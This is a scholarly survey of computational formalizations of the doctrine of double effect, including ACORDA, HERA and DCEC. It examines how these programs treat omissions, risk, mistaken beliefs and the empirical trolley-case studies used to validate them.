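Someone can intend a death that they merely allow, as in Scanlon's hospital cases (bottom row), or bring about a death without intending it, as in Hank's case. Neither a test for intention nor a test for doing can therefore replace the other.

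Philosophers disagree about whether the difference between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. If it does, two choices with identical outcomes may deserve different judgements, which a consequentialist would deny. Berreby and colleagues take no side in their 2018 model, which represents actions and omissions separately so that a programmer can apply either view.

### Doing nothing in the existing programs

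In ACORDA, doing nothing is an option called `watching`, and its only ending is `end(die(5))`. Pereira and Saptawijaya explain that watching is an omission with only a bad consequence, whereas Hank throws the switch to achieve a goal. Only options that serve a goal get an ending that starts with `save_men`. The ban on intentional killing applies only to those endings, so it can never rule out watching. Only a preference rule can do that, usually by comparing numbers of deaths. The hospital staff who want the organs don't fit this scheme, because they achieve a goal by omission.

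The choice rule in the 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues makes the agent either push the man or throw the switch. If we swap the numbers, with one person on the main track and five on the side track, neither action is permissible. The program then has no answer set, although the obvious advice is to do nothing. We could change the rule to allow at most one action instead of exactly one. But the program's conditions apply only to actions that occur, so doing nothing would always be permissible, even in the original case, where it lets five people die.

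HERA represents refraining as an action that appears in none of the equations, so double effect's verdict on it is "not applicable". Lindner and colleagues write, however, that it is permissible to refrain from throwing the switch and from lying. Under the printed definition, if we apply it literally, refraining fails two of the five conditions. It influences nothing, so the agent can't intend any good consequence by it, and its consequences sum to 0, when the sum must be above zero. Without a special exception for refraining, a care robot would not be permitted to lie to Mr Smith or to refrain from lying to him.

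Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's DCEC conditions would give the same result if we encoded doing nothing as an action. Doing nothing starts and ends no fluents, so its net utility can't exceed a positive threshold. The problem doesn't arise in their tests, which cover only the switch and the push.

### No causes or too many

A program that traces chains of events from an agent's actions has no starting point when the agent does nothing. If a child drowns in front of a bystander, the chain from the water to the child's death includes no action by the bystander. In their 2015 paper, Berreby and colleagues mention this as a case where someone may be responsible for an outcome they did not cause.

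The but-for test has the opposite problem. Suppose three people are each standing next to a switch, and none of them acts. If any one of them had acted, the five would have lived, so all three failures are but-for causes of the deaths, as is the failure of anyone else who could have reached a switch in time. But if saving the five had required two people to act together, and nobody moved, no single failure would be a but-for cause, because one person acting alone would have changed nothing.

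Under HERA's definitions, whether inaction causes harm also depends on how we represent it. Let $a_1$ mean that Hank throws the switch, $a_2$ that he refrains, and $c_2:=\neg a_1$ that the five die. If he refrains, $\neg a_1$ is a but-for cause of their deaths, since making $a_1$ true would save them. But $a_2$ is not a cause, because the five still die if we make $a_2$ false and leave $a_1$ false, so that Hank neither throws the switch nor refrains from throwing it. Lindner and colleagues use a separate variable for refraining because $\neg a_1$ can't represent it when there are more than two options, and because they want refraining never to cause harm directly, even though it may allow harm.

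### Null actions, defaults and duties

One way to assess inaction is to add a *null action* and give it consequences. Take the staff who withhold a drug from a patient because five others need his organs. Let $g$ mean that they give him the drug, $w$ that they withhold it, $D$ that he dies and $F$ that the five die, with $F:=\neg D$. One death has utility −1, and the five have utility −5 if they die and 5 if they live. HERA's verdict on withholding the drug depends on how we write the remaining equation:

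| Equation for his death | What happens if we make $w$ false and leave $g$ false | Verdict on withholding |
|---|---|---|
| $D:=\neg g$ | He still dies, so withholding did not cause his death | Not applicable |
| $D:=w$ | He lives, so withholding caused his death | Impermissible, because his death is a means |

The two equations give the same result whichever option the staff choose, so a modeller could not tell which is right by observing what happens to patients. The second equation gives the verdict that Scanlon's case calls for. But if we rewrite Bystander in the same way, with $c_2:=a_2$, refraining causes five deaths and HERA forbids it. If we also treated Ian's inaction this way, he would not be permitted to push the man or to stand still.

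Some programs go further and make the deaths an immediate effect of the null action. Sarmiento and colleagues object to this for the same reason they object to writing a death into the effects of pulling the lever. If a program does both, each of Hank's options fails the doctrine's first condition, and the program never checks whether harm is used as a means.

Another approach is to choose a *default* course of events and count only departures from it. This is better than comparing the world before and after the decision. Sarmiento and colleagues imagine that a hitman shoots one of the people in the trolley story before the trolley changes tracks. Under a before-and-after comparison, the agent at the switch would be to blame for this death, but not under a comparison with the default, because the hitman shoots in both courses of events.

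If the default is that the agent does nothing, inaction can never make a difference. We could instead use the agent's normal routine as the default. A nurse who skips a patient's daily injection would then depart from the default, even though skipping it is an omission. But a routine can itself be negligent. A robot that has never warned anyone about an open hatch does not depart from its routine by staying silent today.

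Duties avoid this difficulty, because a duty can require something that the agent has never done. They also reduce the number of omissions that matter, which is part of their appeal in Foot's account of injuring and failing to aid. DCEC already has an operator for what an agent ought to do, but its first condition checks only whether the agent ought to refrain from an action. For silence, we could add the mirror image:

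$$\Gamma\not\vdash\mathbf{O}\big(a,t,\sigma,happens(action(a,warn),t)\big)$$

Silence would pass only if the background does not prove that the agent ought to give a warning. The modeller therefore has to list the agent's duties, and the agent is excused from any duty left off the list.

### A robot that gives no warning

*ACE modular framework for computational ethics* aims for a precise treatment of omissions, and its 2018 forerunner, by Berreby and colleagues, contains explicit rules for them. In the forerunner, each omission is tied to a particular action, rather than being a single event called "doing nothing", and occurs only if the agent could have performed that action but did not. An omission leaves the world unchanged, but the program gives it causal effects opposite to those of the action. For example, if an agent omits to turn off a light, the omission causes the light to be on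 afterwards.

We can use these rules for a robot that sees Ana walking towards an open hatch:

| Event | Kind | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `warn` | Action by the robot | Ana is approaching the hatch | She is no longer unaware of it |
| `step` | Automatic | Ana is approaching the hatch | She is at the edge and no longer approaching |
| `fall` | Automatic | Ana is at the edge and unaware of the hatch | She is injured and no longer at the edge |

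At time 1 Ana is approaching, so the robot could warn her. It stays silent, and the program records the omission `omit(robot,warn)`. A warning would end the fluent "Ana is unaware", so the omission makes that fluent true. At time 2 Ana is at the edge and still unaware, so she falls. The program links the omission to her unawareness and her unawareness to the fall, and derives that the robot's silence caused the fall. If we rerun the story with a warning, she doesn't fall. If the modeller makes a working speaker a precondition of warning, the program records no such omission for a robot whose speaker is broken.

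This depends on treating Ana's last step as automatic. Warnings normally work by influencing people's choices, so we might prefer to model the step as her own action, with her unawareness as a precondition. The robot's silence then only *enables* her step, and her step causes the fall. The program doesn't carry causation through an enabled choice, so it no longer links the robot to her injury. We can restore the link by adding an optional rule that Berreby and colleagues wrote to represent the legal philosopher John Gardner's view of complicity. Under this rule, whoever enables an action also causes what that action causes. Someone who tells a pursuer where a person is hiding would therefore also be a cause of whatever the pursuer does to that person.

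If Ana's walk in the automatic version is longer, the robot can warn her at time 1, a worker named Ben can warn her at time 2, and she falls at time 3 if both stay silent. Both omissions cause the fall, and it depends on each of them, since either warning would have prevented it. The cruciality test also counts both omissions as crucial, because once either the robot or Ben speaks, nothing else can cause the fall. This result is awkward, since Berreby and colleagues introduce the test partly to show when people who each could have helped might share the blame. To see that two people could have helped, we have to run the test on a story in which the robot warns Ana. Its warning is not crucial there, because Ben could have warned her instead.

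### Refraining in logics of agency

Logics of agency define refraining through the agent's choices, without adding an event for it. Write $[i]\varphi$ for "agent $i$ sees to it that $\varphi$", which requires that the agent's choice guarantees $\varphi$ and that $\varphi$ was not already inevitable. The agent refrains from bringing about $\varphi$ if it sees to it that it does not see to it that $\varphi$:

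$$[i]\neg[i]\varphi$$

This means that an agent refrains from seeing to it that $\varphi$ exactly when it does not see to it that $\varphi$ but had a choice by which it could have done so. A robot that stays silent next to Ana refrains from warning her, but a rock next to her does not, because it could not have warned her. As in the 2018 model, an agent cannot refrain from doing something that was impossible for it.

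Berreby and colleagues also encode a definition of responsibility from this tradition, by Emiliano Lorini and colleagues. An agent is *actively causally responsible* for an outcome if it sees to it that the outcome occurs and the outcome was not inevitable. In the program, the agent meets this definition if its decision made a previously avoidable outcome unavoidable.

If the robot is the only one who can warn Ana, its silence meets this definition. If Ben has a later chance to warn her, the robot's silence does not meet it, because Ben could still have saved her. Ben's silence does, so all the active responsibility falls on whoever had the last opportunity. This may assign the robot too little responsibility, especially if it had good reason to think that Ben wouldn't speak. Berreby and colleagues describe a similar case in which a cook leaves an oven on because he expects the next baker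 to turn it off, but the baker never arrives and a fire starts. The cook's expectation seems to matter to how we judge him, but the definition doesn't take it into account.

### Applying double effect to silence

If omissions can be causes, the usual means test can apply to them. In *Éthique et causalité*, Bourgne (2023) writes the test for the ACE framework as a single rule, under which an action is impermissible if it causes a bad event and that event causes a good one. Suppose Ana's fall trips a sensor, which opens a jammed machine and frees two trapped workers. Applied to omissions, the rule forbids the robot's silence, because the silence causes the fall and the fall causes the workers' release. If something other than the fall frees the workers, the rule no longer applies.

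If nobody benefits from the fall, silence has only a bad effect, yet it satisfies all the 2015 rules for double effect. The proportionality rules among them compare a harm with some good, and here there is no good. For the same reason, the rules don't forbid Hank from throwing the switch towards the man when the main track is empty. The doctrine is meant for choices with both a good and a bad effect, so a program also needs a rule for purely harmful ones. Sarmiento and colleagues list such a rule as a separate principle, which the 2017 framework included.

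That extra rule causes a problem when a robot can't help everyone. Suppose Ana and Carl are walking towards different hatches and the robot has time to warn only one of them. If it warns Carl, it omits to warn Ana. This omission has only a bad effect, because the warning, not the omission, saves Carl. The rule therefore forbids it, and would also forbid omitting to warn Carl if the robot warned Ana. To avoid forbidding both choices, the program has to assess each omission together with what the robot did instead.

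The later account of causation by Sarmiento and colleagues would also need changing to handle these omissions, because it says an event can cause a fluent only if the fluent was false beforehand. Ana was unaware of the hatch before the robot stayed silent, so on this account the silence is not a direct cause of her being unaware afterwards. The robot is cleared of blame for the same reason as the second factory, whose lake was already polluted.

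### If doing nothing is always permitted

An advantage of exempting inaction from assessment is that the agent always has a permitted option. In the footbridge case, Ian may not push, so if standing still were also forbidden, there would be nothing he was allowed to do. The exemption also suits a machine designed to stop when it fails, provided that stopping is safe.

But if omissions were exempt, an agent that never does anything would comply perfectly with double effect. HERA's utilitarian principle forbids refraining in all three of Lindner and colleagues' dilemmas, so a robot that applied both principles would have a reason to throw the switch. Adding the utilitarian principle does not help in the hospital case. If withholding the drug saves five patients and giving it saves one, the utilitarian principle requires the staff to withhold it, and double effect would not forbid the omission.

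Definitions that infer intention from choices can detect the staff's intention, because withholding the drug counts as one option among others. With a utility of −1 for each death, withholding the drug is worth −1 and giving it is worth −5. If the patient were certain to die and leave usable organs whatever the staff did, giving him the drug would also be worth −1, so they would have no reason to withhold it. They therefore intend his death under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. The calculation would be the same if they gave him a lethal injection, so another part of the program would have to distinguish killing him from letting him die.

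The planning version of HERA can also forbid the staff's plan, since its means test deletes bad facts from the effects of automatic events as well as actions. If we delete the patient's death from the effects of his illness, there are no organs and the plan fails. But the same test forbids a transplant from a donor whom nobody could have saved, because his death is just as necessary to the plan. A better rule for omissions would forbid a plan only if the agent could also have prevented the harm.

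We might therefore exempt inaction from the proportionality condition but not from the means test. Ian could then stand still, because the deaths of the five are not a means to anything, while the staff could not withhold the drug to obtain the organs. The program can still forbid every option, however. Suppose the robot can stop Ana only by shoving Ben into the hatch ahead of her, and her fall would free the two trapped workers. The program forbids the shove, because Ben's fall would be a means of saving Ana. It also forbids holding back, because Ana's fall leads to the workers' release, even if the robot holds back only to spare Ben. The conflict disappears if the means test covers only benefits the robot aims at, but the program then needs a record of the robot's goals.

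## Acting under risk and mistaken belief

The doctrine of double effect concerns harm that an agent *foresees*, and people can foresee harm without being certain it will happen. Most of the formalisms cannot represent this uncertainty. In the 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues, an event either occurs or doesn't, and HERA's equations fix every consequence once the agent has chosen. "The agent foresees the man's death" therefore becomes "the man will die". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their 2017 formalization is "devoid of any mechanisms for handling uncertainty".

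A modeller who thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody is on the side track therefore has to round that to 0% or 100%. If the modeller puts a person there, throwing the switch is certain to kill them. If not, throwing the switch has no bad effect to weigh.

Moral theory has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that a rule that always forbids killing an innocent person doesn't tell us how to evaluate an action with a tiny risk of killing one. If the rule forbids any such risk, nobody may drive a car, but if it applies only when death is certain, it forbids almost nothing.

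### What an agent can be unsure of

Hank may be unsure about outcomes, such as whether the man on the side track will jump clear. He may be unsure about the facts, including other people's intentions. For example, he may not know whether a shape on the track is a man or whether Ian shoved somebody on purpose. He may also be unsure about values, such as how bad it is to deceive a patient.

*Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira) mainly deals with uncertain outcomes, though one of its examples concerns an uncertain intention. The 2015 program by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also deals with uncertain intentions, inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Later extensions of DCEC deal with conflicting evidence about the facts, and HERA has a method for uncertain values. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) covers both outcomes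 and values. Its method plans sequences of actions with uncertain results under several moral theories, which may disagree. The theories also need different representations of the situation. For example, utilitarianism needs numerical values, while deontology needs duties.

### Trolley cases with odds

Han and colleagues combine prospective logic programming with P-log, a logic programming language in which the programmer can declare some facts random and state their probabilities.

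In their version of Bystander, the man on the side track will certainly die if Hank throws the switch. The five on the main track may help each other off it, and each gets help with probability 0.6. Anyone without help dies, and anyone with help still dies with probability 0.4. Each of the five therefore dies with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the chance that all five die is $0.64^5$, or about 0.107.

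The program multiplies the chance that all five people die by five and compares the result with the one death on the side track. At a chance of 0.107, the product is about 0.54, so Hank watches. If people who get help die with probability 0.6 instead, the chance rises to 0.254 and the product to about 1.27, so Hank throws the switch. He throws it once the chance that all five die passes 1/5.

But the product counts only the future in which all five die and leaves out those in which one, two, three or four do, so it is lower than the expected number of deaths. With the original figures, the expected number on the main track is 5 × 0.64 = 3.2. If the program counted all of these futures, Hank would throw the switch in both versions. He would do so even if help always worked, because on average two of the five would get no help.

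In the revised Footbridge, Ian shoves a man off the bridge in the hope that he will land near a switch, survive and turn the trolley onto an empty track. The man lands near the switch with probability 0.7, and if he does, he has an even chance of surviving. If he doesn't land near the switch, he lands on the track and dies, though his body may stop the trolley. If he survives, there is a 1% chance that he takes revenge on Ian. The program calculates an expected utility of −0.757 for shoving and −0.840 for watching, so Ian shoves him. If the chance of revenge is 20%, the expected utility of shoving falls to −1.422 and Ian watches.

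This program has no means test and only compares expected utilities. Yet Han and colleagues say in their discussion that double effect forbids the shove, because Ian uses the man as a means of stopping the trolley. They think triple effect permits it, since Ian hopes the man will live. Their code therefore recommends an action that one of their two principles rules out, and changes the recommendation when Ian has more to fear for himself. (The utilities also omit the man's death if he dies near the switch. If we count his death whenever it occurs and keep the other figures, shoving scores about −1.26, and Ian watches even when revenge is unlikely.)

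### A switch that might kill

To see how risk affects each condition, suppose a switch will certainly save five people and will kill a bystander with probability *p*.

Lowering *p* doesn't change the nature of the act, because throwing a switch is still neutral. It doesn't change the result of the means test either. The five are safe whether or not the bystander dies, so his death is a side effect at every value of *p*.

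Right intention is less simple. An agent can intend a death that is very unlikely, although Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think that the perceived probability of success helps determine what an agent intends, which might suggest otherwise. Someone who fires at an enemy from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill him. Similarly, if Hank throws the switch in order to kill the bystander, he violates the second condition whether the chance of death is 1% or 100%.

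For the remaining condition, proportionality, we can extend the earlier rules by replacing each utility with its expected value, so that a risk *p* of one death counts as −*p*. Saving five lives at that risk gives a total of 5 − *p*, which passes easily. The probability matters more when the benefit is smaller. In the table, a life is worth 1 and Hank's hat 0.1.

| What the switch saves | Total above zero (HERA) | Total above 0.5 (DCEC) | Good at least three times the harm |
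|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | Any *p* | Any *p* | Any *p* |
| One person | *p* below 1 | *p* below 0.5 | *p* at most 1/3 |
| A hat | *p* below 0.1 | Never | *p* at most 1/30 |

HERA's rule would let Hank run a 9% risk of killing a stranger to save a hat, while the fixed threshold in DCEC would forbid a risk of one in a million. The ratio does better than either. It still permits very small risks for trivial benefits, but people take such risks whenever they drive to a shop to buy a hat. The 2015 program cannot use *p* because it counts heads, and a group contains either one person or nobody.

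Risk also makes the duty to avoid needless harm more demanding. If sounding a horn would lower *p* from 0.5 to 0.1, Hank should sound it. In a program where the bystander certainly dies either way, the horn would be useless.

### A one per cent chance of a useful death

If the man is on Loop Track, the trolley must hit him for the five to live. Han and colleagues argue that turning the trolley is intentional killing if Ned plans to stop it with the man's body, even when there is only a 1% chance of a collision because the man will almost certainly leap out of the way. Ned must hope for the collision, since otherwise he would have no reason to throw the switch.

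HERA gives the same verdict if we treat the collision as a harm and represent the risk with two causal models. In the model where the man stays put, HERA forbids throwing the switch because the collision is a means to saving the five. In the model where he leaps clear, the five die whatever Ned does, so HERA forbids throwing the switch because it has no good effect for Ned to intend. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on how likely each model is.

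A 1% chance of death can also arise if the man is stuck on the loop but wearing thick padding. The trolley will certainly hit him and slow down, and only one such collision in a hundred is fatal. The collision is a means to saving the five, but his death is not, and hardly anyone would say that Ned intended it.

That was also Ian's excuse on the footbridge, where the man was sure to die. A modeller can block the excuse by using a single variable for being hit and killed, but this makes little sense if people survive 99 collisions out of 100. At some risk of death between 1% and 100%, the modeller must start using separate variables for the collision and the death, and none of the formalisms specifies where. The modeller can avoid this question by counting unpermitted contact as a harm in itself, but the program will then forbid Ned to turn the trolley even if the padding makes the collision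 completely safe.

### Two actions that each pass

One way to make an absolute ban workable is to ignore risks below some threshold. Han and colleagues use thresholds in an example about a jury. A man has died on the track and Ian was on the bridge, but nobody saw what happened. If Ian was not running and the bridge was dry, the program puts the probability that he shoved the man intentionally at 0.97. If he was running and the bridge was slippery, the probability is 0.05, because he may have bumped into the man. The verdict is guilty above 0.95 and not guilty below 0.6. Between those values, the program returns no verdict and the jury needs more evidence.

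Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), object to using probability thresholds in absolute moral rules. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and we can save them only by shooting him. An absolutist may allow the shot if the skier means to kill them, but forbids it if he is innocent. If the rule requires us to be 95% sure of his guilt and we are 97% sure, we may shoot. We may also shoot a second skier who threatens ten other people if separate evidence makes us 97% sure of his guilt. But the probability that both are guilty is 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, so the rule forbids shooting the pair.

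Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that such a rule protects people as individuals, so we should ask whether the evidence against each skier is strong enough, without adding up risks across people. Courts already work this way. A jury that is 97% sure that each of two unconnected defendants is guilty convicts both, although it is less than 95% sure that both are guilty.

This is a good answer for two skiers, but it doesn't help if both actions endanger the same person. Suppose a program may use someone as a means if the risk of killing him is at most 5%, and each of two shoves has a 3% risk. A plan to shove him twice has a risk of $1-0.97^2$, or 5.9%, so the program rejects it. If the program decides about one shove at a time, it approves both, because he has already survived the first when it considers the second.

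An absolutist could instead accept that each action is permissible and the pair is not. Permissions often don't combine, as when you may lend your only car to either of two friends. But lending the car to one friend leaves none for the other, whereas shooting the first skier doesn't weaken the evidence against the second. If the first shot makes the second impermissible, the second group of ten must die because we shot the other skier first.

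The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a non-absolute version of double effect, which can avoid thresholds. It could give a death used as a means ten times the weight of a death that is a side effect, and multiply that weight by the probability of the death. Each shove would then have a weight of 0.3 and the two together about 0.59, with no sudden change in the verdict. But a certain death used as a means would have a weight of only 10, so the program would permit using one person's death to save eleven people.

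Thresholds matter more for software than for a single person because a manufacturer can install the same rule in many machines. If a hundred machines each take an independent 1% risk of killing a different person, the chance of at least one death is about 63%. A rule read as limiting the risk to each individual permits every action, since each person's risk is only 1%, but the manufacturer should expect somebody to die.

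### Beliefs with levels instead of numbers

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord planned to add probabilities to DCEC. *Strength Factors* (2017), from the same group, proposes an uncertainty system for this family of logics. In 2020 Michael Giancola and others in the group applied graded likelihoods to the case of US Airways Flight 1549, which landed in the Hudson River after hitting a flock of birds and losing thrust in both engines. Given an obligation and a set of possibly inconsistent beliefs, their agent looks for the actions most likely to fulfil the obligation.

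The levels are meant for situations in which people are unsure but have no numerical probabilities. In *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents*, Giancola (2023) describes a driver whose light has just turned green. Another car is approaching from the left and speeding up, though its light is now red. The other driver seems likely to run the light, but it would be hard to put a percentage on that.

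In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider an agent that must solve an ethical problem using reports from other agents. In Hank's case, one camera might report that the side track is empty while another reports a man there. The agent must adjudicate between these reports before it tests for means, because the man's death can count as a side effect only if the agent's model includes him.

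To turn the result into a double-effect verdict, a programmer would still have to choose how likely a harm must be before each condition applies. Proportionality is the hardest condition to adapt. A scale of levels only puts beliefs in order, so we can't use it to determine whether one likely rescue outweighs two unlikely deaths. We would have to assign numbers to the levels, which were meant to make numbers unnecessary.

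### Cake or death

Lindner and colleagues represent uncertainty about values by giving HERA several causal agency models with different utilities and a probability for each. Their example is Stuart Armstrong's "Cake or Death" problem, in which a robot can bake a cake or kill three people, but doesn't know whether cakes are good or bad, or whether deaths are good or bad. The four combinations give four models, each with an initial probability of 0.25.

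The robot learns by watching people. It assumes that they praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and the reverse for condemnation. After each observation it updates the four probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then adds up the probabilities of the models in which double effect permits an action, which Lindner and colleagues call its *belief in permissibility*:

| | Baking a cake | Killing three people |
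|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After somebody praises a cake | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| After somebody also condemns a death | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The doctrine does not by itself protect the three people here. In half of the models their deaths have positive utility, so killing them has no bad effect and satisfies every condition. A ban on using harm as a means helps only if the program already identifies harm correctly.

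Lindner and colleagues don't specify how strong the belief must be before the robot may act, though they suggest that a robot should hesitate and ask people when its ethical principles conflict. The measure also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. If a robot is 80% sure that it is permitted to bake a cake and 80% sure that it is permitted to kill someone, the measure is the same for both, but the robot should check the second much more carefully.

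HERA's robot is uncertain about utilities but not about the doctrine. *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* holds that what we should do depends on how likely double effect and utilitarianism are to be true. Suppose that Ian is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in double effect. Pushing the man saves four lives on balance, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If breaking the doctrine is as bad as losing 20 lives, the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and he should push. If it is as bad as losing 50, the expected loss is 5, and he should not. If no number of lives can outweigh breaking the doctrine, even 1% confidence in it is enough to forbid pushing, which seems to give that 1% too much influence.

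### A side track that was not empty

Suppose Hank is sure that the side track is empty, but a man is lying there out of sight. Hank throws the switch and the man dies. If we apply double effect to what Hank believed, the action had no bad effect and was permissible. If we apply it to the facts, one man died as a side effect of saving five, which is also permissible. His mistake doesn't change the verdict, but other mistakes do:

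| What the agent believes | What is there | Verdict relative to belief | Verdict relative to fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hank: the side track is empty | One man | Permissible | Permissible |
| Hank: the side track is empty | Six people | Permissible | Impermissible, as six die to save five |
| Ned: a sandbag is on the loop | A man | Permissible | Impermissible, as his body is the means |
| Ned: a man is on the loop | A sandbag | Impermissible | Permissible, as nobody is harmed |

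McMahan distinguished these two senses of "permissible" in discussing Alfred, who gives his wife a cure that he believes is poison. Most of the formalisms have only one description of the situation, so the modeller chooses between the two senses by deciding whether it contains the facts or the agent's beliefs about them.

DCEC's background can include both the fact that six people are on the side track and the statement that Hank believes nobody is there. The two don't conflict, because a belief may be false. Of the 2017 conditions, F3a and F3b concern what Hank intends, while F2 and F4 concern what actually happens. Hank's intentions are good, but throwing the switch fails F2 because it kills more people than it saves. If the background contains only Hank's own beliefs about the track, the same action passes.

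An agent can use only the information it has, so a program that guides its own choices has to apply the conditions to its own beliefs. Somebody who can see the six people should still stop Hank, even though he is doing nothing wrong given what he believes. Likewise, a separate safety monitor with a better camera should use its own information rather than check whether the agent reasoned correctly from a false belief.

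Judging the agent afterwards may require a third standard. If a robot believed the side track was empty because it never turned its camera that way, judging it by its beliefs would excuse its carelessness. We could instead judge it by what it should have believed given the evidence it could easily have obtained. A robot that looked and had good grounds for being 98% sure the track was empty would pass this test. With a 2% chance that six people were there, it should have expected 0.12 deaths on the side track against five on the main one, so it was right to throw the switch even if all six died.

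## What trolley cases can and cannot validate

Researchers who formalize double effect usually test their programs on trolley cases, and several say that the programs' verdicts match ordinary people's judgments. Their evidence about those judgments comes from a few studies published in 2006 and 2007. These studies found that many people care whether a harm is a means to the good outcome, but they also found considerable disagreement, which the formal papers mostly leave out.

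### What people said about the cases

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, collected answers from about 5,000 visitors to a website. The visitors came from 120 countries, though most were from English-speaking ones. Each read four of 19 scenarios, including a control in which it cost nothing to avoid a death. The paper analyses four scenarios and counts only the first one each person saw, so that earlier cases could not influence the answer. About 2,600 people judged each pair:

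| Pair | Case | Share who found the action permissible |
|---|---|---|
| First | Bystander (a passenger turns the train) | 89% |
| First | Footbridge | 11% |
| Second | Loop Track | 56% |
| Second | Man-in-front | 72% |

The first pair shows a larger difference but tells us less about double effect. Hauser and colleagues point out that in Footbridge, unlike Bystander, the man's death is a means, the agent touches him, and the agent creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. Any of these could explain the 78-point difference. They wrote the second pair to isolate the first explanation, since Ned and Oscar both throw a switch that redirects a train. The difference there is 16 points, which is too large to be chance in a sample of this size. So whether a harm is a means affects some people's judgements, but most people still permit Ned to do what double effect forbids.

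The majority on Loop Track is also small enough to disappear in some groups. Turning the train was permissible to 61% of women and 49% of men, and to 48% of people in their twenties and 61% of people in their sixties. In every group large enough to test, more people permitted Man-in-front than Loop Track, so the direction of that difference is much more stable than the verdict on Loop Track.

Comparing groups doesn't show how many individuals draw the distinction. Only 5.8% of people who saw both cases in one session judged them differently. Hauser and colleagues suspected that people gave matching answers because the stories were so similar. About 20 weeks later, they wrote to people who had seen only one of the cases, and had either forbidden Loop Track or permitted Man-in-front, and asked them to judge the other. All 207 who replied had first given an answer that fits double effect, but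 only 33% forbade Loop Track and permitted Man-in-front, while the rest judged the two cases alike.

People who judged the two cases differently could rarely say why. Of the 23 explanations in Hauser and colleagues' paper that did not add facts to the stories, only three identified any factual difference between the cases. Mikhail, a co-author of that paper, thinks we should expect this. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), he compares moral knowledge to grammar, which people follow without being able to state its rules.

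In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006), 332 people rated actions from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory) instead of answering yes or no. Six pairs of stories differed only in whether the harm was a means or a side effect. In every pair, people rated the action as more acceptable when the harm was a side effect, by an average of 0.24 to 1.12 points depending on the pair. These averages don't show how many people thought one action permissible and the other not.

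The same study measured two other influences, which lets us compare their sizes in one set of stories about a runaway boxcar:

| What changes | Example | Average difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is a means or a side effect | A lever drops a man in front of the boxcar to slow it, or drops him as a side effect of diverting it | 0.50 |
| The agent acts or omits to act | The agent pulls a lever to drop the man, or declines to pull one that would keep him from falling | 0.70 |
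| The agent touches the victim or doesn't | The agent pushes the man, or pulls a lever to drop him | 1.07 |

Physical contact affected people's judgements about twice as much as whether the harm was a means or a side effect. The formal systems mostly give Footbridge and Drop Man the same verdict for the same reason, so they leave out physical contact, the largest influence in the table. This is a gap in a model of human judgement, but it may be a virtue in a moral theory, since it is hard to see why pushing someone should be much worse than dropping him.

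### The test suites

The four main formalisms rest on very few cases:

| System | Cases its authors ran | Result | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACORDA | Six trolley cases, with variants of Footbridge and Loop Track | All six as intended | Majority verdicts, taken from Mikhail |
| 2015 program | Switch and push, in one scene | Both as intended | Experimental findings |
| HERA | Trolley, boat and lie | Permits the first two, forbids the lie | No human data for these verdicts |
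| DCEC | Switch and push, each saving two people | Both as intended | The first pair in Hauser and colleagues |

HERA should not be scored in the same way as the others. Lindner and colleagues chose ethical principles that give different verdicts on the three dilemmas because they want a robot to have several moral views available. They do not claim that HERA's double effect principle reproduces public opinion.

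The tests of the 2015 program and DCEC are weak evidence for a means test because they use only Bystander and Footbridge. A program whose only rule is "never push anyone" would pass both. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite all four of Hauser and colleagues' scenarios but simulate only the first two, not the pair designed to isolate double effect.

ACORDA's six cases are a better test. We can see how much better by using them to score two simple rival rules, built from the other explanations that Hauser and colleagues list. One rule forbids harming anybody by physical contact. The other forbids harming anybody by creating a new threat, but allows the agent to redirect an existing one.

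| | Bystander | Footbridge | Loop Track | Man-in-front | Drop Man | Collapse Bridge | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict used for ACORDA | Permit | Forbid | Forbid | Permit | Forbid | Permit | |
| No harm as a means | Permit | Forbid | Forbid | Permit | Forbid | Permit | 6 |
| No harm by contact | Permit | Forbid | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | 4 |
| No harm by a new threat | Permit | Forbid | Permit | Permit | Forbid | Forbid | 4 |

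Double effect matches two more cases than either rival only if Loop Track counts as forbidden. If we instead follow the 56% majority in Hauser and colleagues, who judged it permissible, double effect matches one fewer case and each rival matches one more, so all three rules score five out of six. A shift of a few percentage points on one survey question is therefore enough to remove double effect's lead.

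### When the modeller knows the answer

Pereira and Saptawijaya define appropriate decisions as those that, in adhering to double effect, "conform with those the majority of people make". They therefore knew the answer to each case before they encoded it. This is not dishonest, and a program that could not reproduce the standard verdicts would be of little use. But agreement is weak evidence if the modeller can keep adjusting the encoding until the verdicts match.

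Small choices in the code can determine the verdict. In ACORDA's Loop Track program, the man, John, is heavy and on the side track. In the Man-in-front program, the only facts about the man, Jack, are `human(jack)` and `in_front_of(rock,jack)`. The program has no fact stating that he is heavy, and none using `on_side` to place him on the track, although he is standing there. If we add `on_side(jack)` and `heavy(jack)`, the program derives that Jack, as well as the rock, slows the trolley, and therefore that Oscar kills him intentionally. The constraint then eliminates the option of throwing the switch.

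Pereira and Saptawijaya's encoding is a fair reading of the story, in which the object slows the trolley. However, the modeller already knows from the story what slows the trolley, which is most of what a means test is supposed to determine.

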